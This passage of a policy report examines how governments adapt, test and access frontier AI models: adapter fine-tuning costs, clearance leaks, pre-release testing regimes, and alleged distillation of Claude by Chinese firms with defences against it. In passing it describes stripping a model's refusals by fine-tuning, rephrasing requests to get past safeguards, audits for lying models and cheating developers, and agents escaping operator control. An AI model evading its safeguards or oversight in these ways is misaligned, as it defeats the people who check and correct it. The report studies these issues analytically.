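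A weapons laboratory is well placed to write graders because it already has simulations that predict how a material or component will behave. The model could propose designs, and the laboratory could score them with the simulation. Checking answers also matters when a laboratory uses a model without training it. A commenter under van der Weij's post thought o3 was far too willing to bluff, and hoped that Los Alamos had used it only for tasks whose answers staff could verify.

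### Low-rank adapters

The weights of a language model are stored in hundreds of large tables of numbers, called matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Full fine-tuning may change every number in these matrices. Low-rank adaptation uses fewer computing resources. It leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition, BA, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W.

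A weight matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains 67,108,864 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two smaller matrices, A with 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B with 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Together they contain 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as W. For an input x, the output becomes Wx + B(Ax). A reduces the 8,192 numbers in x to 16, and B expands those 16 to 8,192. Training usually starts with B set to zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

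The adapter can only make changes that pass through those 16 numbers. This is often enough for a narrow task, because the model can already write and reason and needs only a small adjustment to match the house style. Teaching it a large body of new facts may require a higher rank or full fine-tuning.

The adapter is useful to a government because it is a separate file. The company could supply W, the Pentagon could keep B and A to itself, and removing them would restore the commercial model. But the adapter works only with the W it was trained on, so if the company replaced its base model, the Pentagon would have to train again. Merging the adapter into W and sending the result back to the company would not keep the adapter secret, because the company could subtract W and recover everything the training added. Neither summary of the March report mentions adapters, and the Pentagon may have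 full fine-tuning in mind.

### How little computing this takes

A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each parameter, processing a token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the weights should change takes about four more. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the estimate counts only the active ones. Training an adapter reduces the arithmetic by up to a third, because the program doesn't calculate changes to the original weights, and it reduces memory use by more.

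Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The table compares this with other runs and with 10²⁶ operations, a reporting threshold first set by a 2023 US executive order. The ministry's row assumes three passes through 2,000 assessments of 5,000 tokens each, with their source material. The SEA-LION and Llama 3 rows apply the same formula to the training runs described in Section 1.

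| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry's assessments | 100 billion | 30 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00002% |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 100 billion | 1 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.0006% |
| SEA-LION's continued pre-training | 70 billion | 200 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.08% |
| Pre-training a Llama 3 model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6% |

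Reaching the threshold would take about 167,000 runs like the one in the second row. Reinforcement fine-tuning takes more compute because the model also has to generate the drafts, which adds about two operations per parameter for each token. With 20,000 tasks, 16 drafts per task and 5,000 tokens per draft, the total is about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, still a tiny fraction of the threshold.

Vox puts the capacity of Venado, a machine Los Alamos already owns, at around 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ operations a second. That is a peak figure, and real training runs well below it. At a tenth of the peak, Venado could do the billion-token fine-tuning in ten minutes and the ministry's job in under twenty seconds, not counting the time to load the model. It would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so it is fast enough to adapt a frontier model but far too slow to build one.

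A compute threshold can't catch fine-tuning, because it was designed to catch the training of new models. Fine-tuning starts with abilities that another organisation has already built, and how much it changes the model's behaviour depends little on how much computing it uses. Stripping the refusals from a Llama model, as Section 1 mentioned, cost under $200. Regulators could also count the computing that went into the base model, but then even the smallest adapter on a large enough model would exceed the threshold, and the count still wouldn't show what the adapter does. Almost any government can afford ten minutes on a large machine, so the constraint is getting the weights or finding a provider willing to do the training.

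### Leaks between clearance levels

If the Pentagon trained one model on Top Secret reports and let staff with only Secret clearance use it, the model may repeat word for word a passage that appeared many times in the training data. More often, it would probably reveal a fact without quoting anything, for instance by correcting an officer's guess about a missile's range. A retrieval system can refuse to fetch a Top Secret passage for this officer, but trained weights have no labels showing which report each fact came from. The Pentagon could train the model not to reveal Top Secret information, or filter its answers, but users of commercial models regularly get around both safeguards by rephrasing their requests.

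The safe arrangement is to train a separate version of the model for each classification level, using only material that all its users may see. This is practical with two or three levels. But agencies also divide secrets into compartments, and clearance for one doesn't give access to another. Ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations of access. Adapters would help, since the Pentagon could train one per compartment and load only those a user is cleared for, but adapters trained separately don't always work well when combined.

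The three nuclear laboratories' shared model raises a milder form of the same problem. Homeland Security Newswire presents the method as a way to protect each laboratory's data, because the laboratories exchange only weights. The documents stay at each laboratory, but weights can contain pieces of their training text. The laboratories signed a memorandum on data management and the transfer of weights before they started, which suggests they saw some risk in sharing the weights.

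Theft is a related worry because adapters are small. For a model with 100 billion parameters in matrices like the one above, a full set of rank-16 adapters would take up less than a gigabyte. A thief who already had the base model could copy the adapters onto a memory stick and obtain whatever they had learned from a whole archive.

Nobody seems to have publicly measured the gain to weigh against these risks. Rajamanickam's complaint that commercial models fall short is credible, but he attributes this to missing data, much of which retrieval can supply. The relevant comparison is therefore between a fine-tuned model with retrieval and the ordinary model with retrieval. The Pentagon could design its trial on unclassified data to make this comparison at little risk.

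Retrieval will probably work better than training for questions of fact. Training should do better on jargon, format and calibrated confidence, and a model can learn much of that from material of low classification. The case for training on the most sensitive documents is therefore fairly narrow. It is strongest for a small group who all hold the same clearances and work on the same problem, such as the weapons designers at Los Alamos, and weakest for a model that the whole department shares.

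## Government testing of unreleased models

Government testers can get a model weeks before any customer does, often with its safeguards switched off. Both are better terms than the Pentagon has under the contracts in Section 2. But their access is temporary, and its stated purpose is to learn what a model can do, particularly whether it would help someone attack computers or make weapons. In the United States the main testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, and now the NSA. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI).

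### What testers receive

CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

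Testers want the safeguards off because a refusal shows little about what a model can do. If a tester asks the public version to break into a hospital's patient records and it refuses, the tester learns only that it refuses that wording. The model might still comply for someone who found a better wording, or who stole the weights and trained the refusal away. The developer can switch off its filters for one account, but to remove refusals learned in training it has to supply a different version of the model, such as one saved before safety training.

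Testers may also get help from the developer's staff. NIST mentions joint research and exchanges of information, but not access to source code or training data. OpenAI promised more in agreements it signed in November 2026 with four private evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, and can talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study models while OpenAI is still training them. Someone with that access could learn a good deal about how to build a model, but NIST describes nothing comparable for CAISI.

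Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much seeing a model's internal workings helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to do three auditing jobs and varied how far into the audited model these networks could see. Asking more questions and using a larger auditing network helped more than seeing inside when the job was to estimate whether a model treats two groups differently. Seeing inside was decisive for catching a developer that passes off the answer to one question as the answer to another. In the third job, detecting lies by four open-weight language models, seeing the first internal layer helped, but seeing other layers added little. Two of the three jobs used small classifiers built for the experiment, and none resembles a test of hacking ability, so the results are only suggestive for CAISI. They imply that a tester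 who sees only questions and answers would struggle to catch a developer that cheats.

### Britain's access

AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a written answer to parliament from the minister responsible (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government seldom discloses which ones. Asked in parliament in January 2026 whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on testing (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In June, however, the government told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

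AISI's position worsened in September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official, who said the administration wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either the policy allows sharing once the American review is over, or officials haven't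 applied it every time.

In October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he named no others. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget of $10 million a year, based on figures in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and nearly three years of experience with these companies. Even so, Washington could apparently still move it back in the queue with a request.

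### Executive Order 14409

The American system became more formal on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary early-access programme.

The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored.

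Under the voluntary programme, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and it can work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public launch. For example, a developer that planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone in December could give the government access from 1 September.

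An earlier draft of the executive order set the period at 90 days. Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. David Sacks, his AI adviser, welcomed the change because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

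Developers can refuse access, and the order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that developers still can't refuse the label, because the NSA assigns it using a benchmark they can neither see nor contest. He is right about the order's wording, but the label alone imposes no duty on the developer, and the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without access to it.

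Pressure on developers is more likely to come from the government's other dealings with them. TechTarget questions whether the programme will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies, and a supplier that saw how the Pentagon treated Anthropic might well hesitate to refuse. Later in June, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

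### The unpublished framework

The White House presented the detailed framework for the programme to selected companies on 4 August. It had not published the document by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. The White House reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release.

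Even companies that attended the meetings have been unsure of the details, because the White House didn't let them scan or photograph the final text. In September, people involved told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that they still didn't know how to begin a review, who would examine the model, or exactly which models were covered. One described the definition of covered models as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Companies that weren't invited know even less, and some in the industry worry that this will keep those companies from opting in, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

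The framework excludes open-weight models, and under one of its clauses it places no restrictions on them after release. Once such a model is released, testers can download it without the programme. But testing before release is especially valuable for these models, because the developer can't recall them if testers find a problem later. The exclusion probably matters little as long as the best closed models are far better at hacking than open-weight ones, as they were in the July comparison with Kimi K3. Chinese developers would be unlikely to join a voluntary American programme anyway.

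### The NSA and "all the models"

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wants "access to all the models" and will take advantage of it. He didn't say which models it already uses or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government facility, or testing security on classified networks.

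Kosiba may have been thinking at least as much about using models as about evaluating them. In a separate June directive, the administration told intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay, and to buy from several suppliers.

The testing programme could also give the NSA access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in March that it had been assured the NSA would not use its classified service, but that assurance doesn't clearly cover testing under the June order.

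### The European Union's legal power

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office a legal right to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies with the law, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. A developer that doesn't provide access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, whereas the American framework has no process for reporting them publicly.

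The EU has a firmer right to test models than AISI or CAISI, but that right probably starts later in a model's life. The Act applies to models that developers place on the EU market, so the AI Office would struggle to demand one that is unreleased or available only to American organisations. The Office must also give reasons for each request, while CAISI can test whatever a developer is willing to share.

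Governments may also get less access by legal compulsion than through cooperation. CAISI gets versions of models without safeguards because developers choose to supply them, and a developer compelled by law might argue that it only has to hand over the model it sells. RUSI expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated, which would make this a bigger problem.

### Using test access for operations or training

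Besides measuring an unreleased model's hacking ability, a test can reveal software flaws that an agency could use. If testers ask the model to look for flaws in a common make of router and it finds a new one, they may have a way into every router of that make. The NSA does both cyber defense and spying, so it would have a reason to tell the manufacturer but might prefer to keep the flaw secret. The June order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches, but it doesn't require testers to tell the clearinghouse about flaws they find during the 30 days.

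The administration is fairly open about using the models for defence, which goes beyond measuring what they can do. The US official in Mint's account wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The order also provides for agencies, local authorities and critical infrastructure operators to receive covered frontier models for cyber defence, where appropriate.

There is less evidence about offensive use. The New York Times reported in August that the NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, and Defense One adds that the agency had obtained exceptions from Anthropic. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This seems to be separate from the 30-day programme, but it shows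 that testing can come close to operations, because a successful test on a real Chinese network would give the NSA a list of weaknesses in that network. Defense One does not say whether the agency used live networks or replicas.

Test access would also be enough for some work related to training. Goyal and colleagues point out that even API access lets people distil a frontier model or extract some of its training data. At 100 tokens a second, one continuous stream of answers would produce about 260 million tokens in 30 days. Four streams would produce the billion tokens assumed in Section 3's fine-tuning example, and with the safeguards off, the output could include material that the public version refuses to write. None of the accounts of government testing mentions anyone doing this. On $10 million a year, CAISI could do little with a model of its own. Bulk copying should also be easy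 to spot if the framework's logs record how much each person uses the model.

It is unclear whether the rules would allow it. NIST's announcement doesn't cover who may use the outputs, how long testers can keep them, or whether testers may fine-tune a model. *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (Rozen, Acharya and Shakil) reports that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

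The executive order goes a little further by making early access subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, nondisclosure and "use". A restriction on use could confine the government to testing, but the order leaves the wording to the framework and presumably to agreements with each company. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises developers to assess the scope of the access and its protections. A careful developer would presumably want a ban on training with the outputs and a date for deleting them. It would also want to know who owns the computers hosting the "high-security environment". If the government does, officials would hold the weights of an unreleased model, and the developer would have to trust them to delete their copy.

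### Whether outsiders can check the results

The main argument for early access is that it gives defenders time. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American developers had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies studied the problem with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A government is clearly better off hearing this from the developers than from an attacker. But, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes, the statement doesn't identify the affected systems, so a bank can't tell whether it uses any of them, and outside cryptographers can't check the agencies' conclusion.

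Some secrecy is reasonable. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. Models can also score misleadingly well on questions they saw in training, which Max Fenkell of Scale AI gives as a reason to keep test data private. Scale, which developed a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, still published the overall results in October. The best of about 30 models got roughly 67 per cent on the benchmark's 600 questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

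These are good reasons to hide the questions, but they don't explain why the White House also hides who reviews a model or how it chooses trusted partners. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public will not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result. Campus Technology adds that customers and smaller developers can't tell whether officials apply the rules consistently. I found no published safeguard that would address either complaint.

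CAISI used to publish some of its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June report in the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The Associated Press found in November that the centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money.

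The centre still publishes some general advice. In October it joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in publishing guidance on AI agents that escape their operators' control, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes. But customers can't learn from general advice how a particular model performed.

AISI could provide a partial check, because a muted American finding would be easier to notice if British testers had examined the same model. That depends on AISI getting access to the model and on the British government being willing to publish AISI's findings.

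## Training another model on Claude's answers

American companies and agencies accuse several Chinese AI developers of collecting Claude's answers through customer accounts and using them as training data to improve their existing models. This case is the best available evidence of how much a customer can do toward training a model without the provider's consent.

### The February 2026 allegations

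On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), this broke its terms of service and its rule against commercial use in China.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. It wanted examples of Claude writing software and using tools over many steps. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had more than 3.4 million, on similar subjects as well as data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, but they were more varied. It had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and produce replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

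Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the timing of the activity fitted the company's public product plans. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but this is limited evidence of copying because ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models.

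Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with these companies and has long supported chip export controls, which it thinks distillation undermines. It also hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its counts. But others have made similar claims. In April testimony to a House committee, Mahmood cited a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of the same practice. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters in November that the company was finding it harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This implies that Moonshot had been getting such data before.

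### Alibaba and the September report

On 10 June Anthropic wrote to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba, a much larger company than the three it had named in February. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the letter at length. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. It called this the largest known distillation attack on the company.

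Anthropic's reported figures rose again on 10 September, when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers several kinds of misuse. The table combines the February figures with the September figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Company | February account | September report | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
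| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Named, but for a proxy service | Coding, tool use |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, June and July | Reasoning |

The two sets of figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. The periods overlap, yet the September total is five times the June total and involves only about 3,500 accounts. Anthropic may have found a separate operation or changed how it attributes traffic, so the two totals can't safely be added together.

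In September, Anthropic also made the more specific claim that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to fine-tune three generations of Qwen models. If so, the collected answers went into products. The number of exchanges alone can't show this, because a developer may throw away much of what it collects.

The companies have said little in reply. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the letter, according to a story carried by Euronext. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture, not from distillation. This account of K3's gains is not a denial that Moonshot collected Claude's answers.

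### Links to the Chinese state

All the accused are companies, and the public evidence that any of them acted for the Chinese state is weak. The strongest official statement is a joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued on 8 September. It covered six companies, including StepFun, which isn't in the table. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies thought the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". But a government can be aware of something without ordering or funding it, and the agencies weren't certain even of awareness.

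According to CyberScoop, the advisory also infers from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. Scale is poor evidence for this, because a company that wants to catch up with a stronger competitor has a commercial reason to collect as many answers as it can.

Reuters looked for evidence of a policy in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents, and Khaleej Times published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In January, eight government agencies published a policy package that supports distillation for industrial uses, because small models are cheaper to run in factories. The government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models, and a manufacturer could follow the policy by distilling a Chinese one. Chinese developers have recently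 asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, so the ministry probably knows about the practice by now, but companies carrying out a state programme would have less need to ask.

Anthropic's September report also contained signs of Chinese state users. Moonshot had allegedly been passing some of its customers' questions to Claude without telling them. One customer, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Other forwarded traffic contained material from a Chinese police case-management system, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. This shows that soldiers and police use Chinese chatbots. If anything, it is evidence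 against the state directing the scheme, since a government in charge would be unlikely to want its police files on an American company's servers.

In Washington's view, Alibaba has one more official tie. The Pentagon put the company on a list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, two days before Anthropic's letter. Alibaba sued to overturn the listing on 23 June, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. The listing is not evidence of who decided to collect Claude's answers.

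The clearest example of a public institution training on the outputs of an American model is Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers described in a November 2024 paper training a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1. They published their method, and nothing in the Reuters account suggests that a ministry asked for the work.

China's government rejects the accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a statement from 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American side has no actual evidence and applies a double standard, because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry gave no examples of such distillation. The Associated Press (2026) reported that China also rejected the September advisory.

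### How distillation works

The simplest method needs only written answers from the stronger model, called the teacher. A developer writes prompts, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. The training is the supervised fine-tuning described in Section 3, with the teacher's text in place of a human analyst's. The Shanghai researchers chose about 5,000 answers from o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 training examples in two languages.

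A written answer contains only the tokens that the teacher chose. A student can learn more from each token if it also sees the probabilities that the teacher gave to the alternatives. Let p(v) be the teacher's probability for token v, and s(v) the student's. Training on written answers minimises −ln s(t), where t is the token the teacher wrote. Training on the full probabilities minimises a sum over the whole vocabulary:

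L = −Σ p(v) ln s(v)

Suppose the teacher is about to state a confidence level. It gives "moderate" a probability of 0.7, "high" 0.2 and "low" 0.1, while the student gives the same words 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the teacher writes "moderate", the loss on the written answer is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and training pushes the student towards that word alone. If the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead, the loss is 1.39, and it reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student therefore learns from this one example that "high" was a reasonable second choice. To learn this from written answers, it would need to see many similar cases in which the teacher wrote "high" about one time in five.

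APIs rarely supply these probabilities. A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, so a full list for each token of an answer would be enormous, and most customers have no use for it. Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes token probabilities and reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its answer) as intellectual property that a provider may give away to competitors. In its basic form, the method also requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens.

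An open-weight teacher avoids most of these problems, because a government that has downloaded the weights can calculate every probability itself.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers in the reinforcement fine-tuning described in Section 3. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude this way. The student learns from its own attempts, so the method works only if the student occasionally produces a good one.

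When a developer uses Claude to grade answers, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the developer gained. If DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges to grade single attempts, with 16 attempts per task, it could have covered about 9,400 tasks. At an assumed 200 tokens per grade, Claude would have written only 30 million tokens. A well-chosen set of that size could improve a model more than a much larger set of routine code.

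### The cost of 16 million exchanges

Anthropic gave no token counts in February, so an estimate of the data needs an assumption. If Claude wrote 2,000 tokens per exchange, the three companies collected

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens.

At $20 per million output tokens, that would cost about $640,000. The price depends on the model, and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives $50 for Anthropic's Fable, which would bring the total to $1.6 million. Both totals leave out the text the companies sent to Claude. Coding requests often include long files, so the real bill may have been much higher.

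Either sum is small for a company that trains large models. Training the student model also takes a modest amount of computing. By the formula in Section 3, one pass over 32 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.3 × 10²² operations. Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, could do that in about four hours at a tenth of its peak speed.

Thirty-two billion tokens is only about 0.2 per cent of the 15 trillion that Meta used to pre-train Llama 3. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of the Llama 3 total. That is more text than AI Singapore used for its continued pre-training, and it would cost about $6 million at $20 per million tokens.

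The comparison with pre-training shows that nobody built a model from Claude's answers alone. It is weaker evidence of how valuable those answers were, because fine-tuning needs far less data than pre-training. The hypothetical ministry's fine-tuning job in Section 3 used 30 million tokens, about a thousandth of what the three companies may have collected.

### What a student can learn this way

A distilled model's test scores can be misleading. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teacher models on the questions from standard tests, then trained students on the teachers' outputs about other subjects. Every student improved on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, even when its training data consisted only of number sequences written by the teacher. A student can therefore pick up knowledge tied to a test without seeing the test. If a Chinese developer's model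 scores close to Claude after distillation, some of the similarity may come from such knowledge, and the model may do worse on unfamiliar work.

The same researchers studied a teacher model with a hidden habit of refusing whenever its input contains a certain trigger. If the training text has no examples of the trigger causing a refusal, the student has little from which to learn the habit. This gives some support to Anthropic's warning that distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. A developer that wants useful answers has no reason to keep examples of Claude refusing, so its model would learn few refusals from Claude, though the developer can still train the model to refuse.

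By the same logic, safeguards should limit what a student model learns. If Claude declines to write an attack on a piece of software, its answer contains no attack to learn from. That may partly explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than the best closed models in the July hacking tests, though it may simply be a weaker model. Anthropic's strongest models seem to have contributed little anyway. The company found only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills and gave up.

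Recent work on defences shows that a teacher model's answers can be correct but less useful for training a student. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) changed the style of a teacher's answers by slightly adjusting its internal calculations. The answers stayed largely correct, but students learned less from them. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), researchers had a model write good reasoning and then rewrite it to be less instructive. Two capable open-weight students did worse after training on the rewritten version. When the researchers asked the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning from the start, the students' accuracy stayed within 3 per cent of normal.

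These students had only about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. *DistillGuard* (2026), another test of defences, used a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. The results may not hold for Alibaba, which has far larger models and many engineers who can inspect the data.

The Chinese companies' experience is probably more informative, although the accounts of it come from unnamed people. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the work told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to its delay. Another person said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. If losing the answers slowed these companies, the answers must have been useful to them.

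Claude's answers can't replace computing power, however. A US rule of November 2026 threatens Moonshot's access to the computers it rents overseas. If it loses them, the company reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mostly affect the later training behind intermediate releases, while limits on computing affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

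People disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Their view fits the evidence better, because all of these companies pre-train large models, and none could have done so with only 32 billion or even 300 billion tokens of Claude's text.

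A government without a base model could start from an open-weight one, as the Shanghai researchers did with Qwen, and use a commercial model to teach it narrow skills, such as legal drafting in the government's own language. Access plus open weights might well be enough for that. The government would still need a better teacher model each time it wanted a large improvement. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation leaves a developer waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

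### How providers detect and restrict it

A single request seldom reveals distillation, but a pattern across many requests can. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Ordinary work doesn't easily explain tens of thousands of near-copies of that prompt, all about the same narrow skill, coming from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

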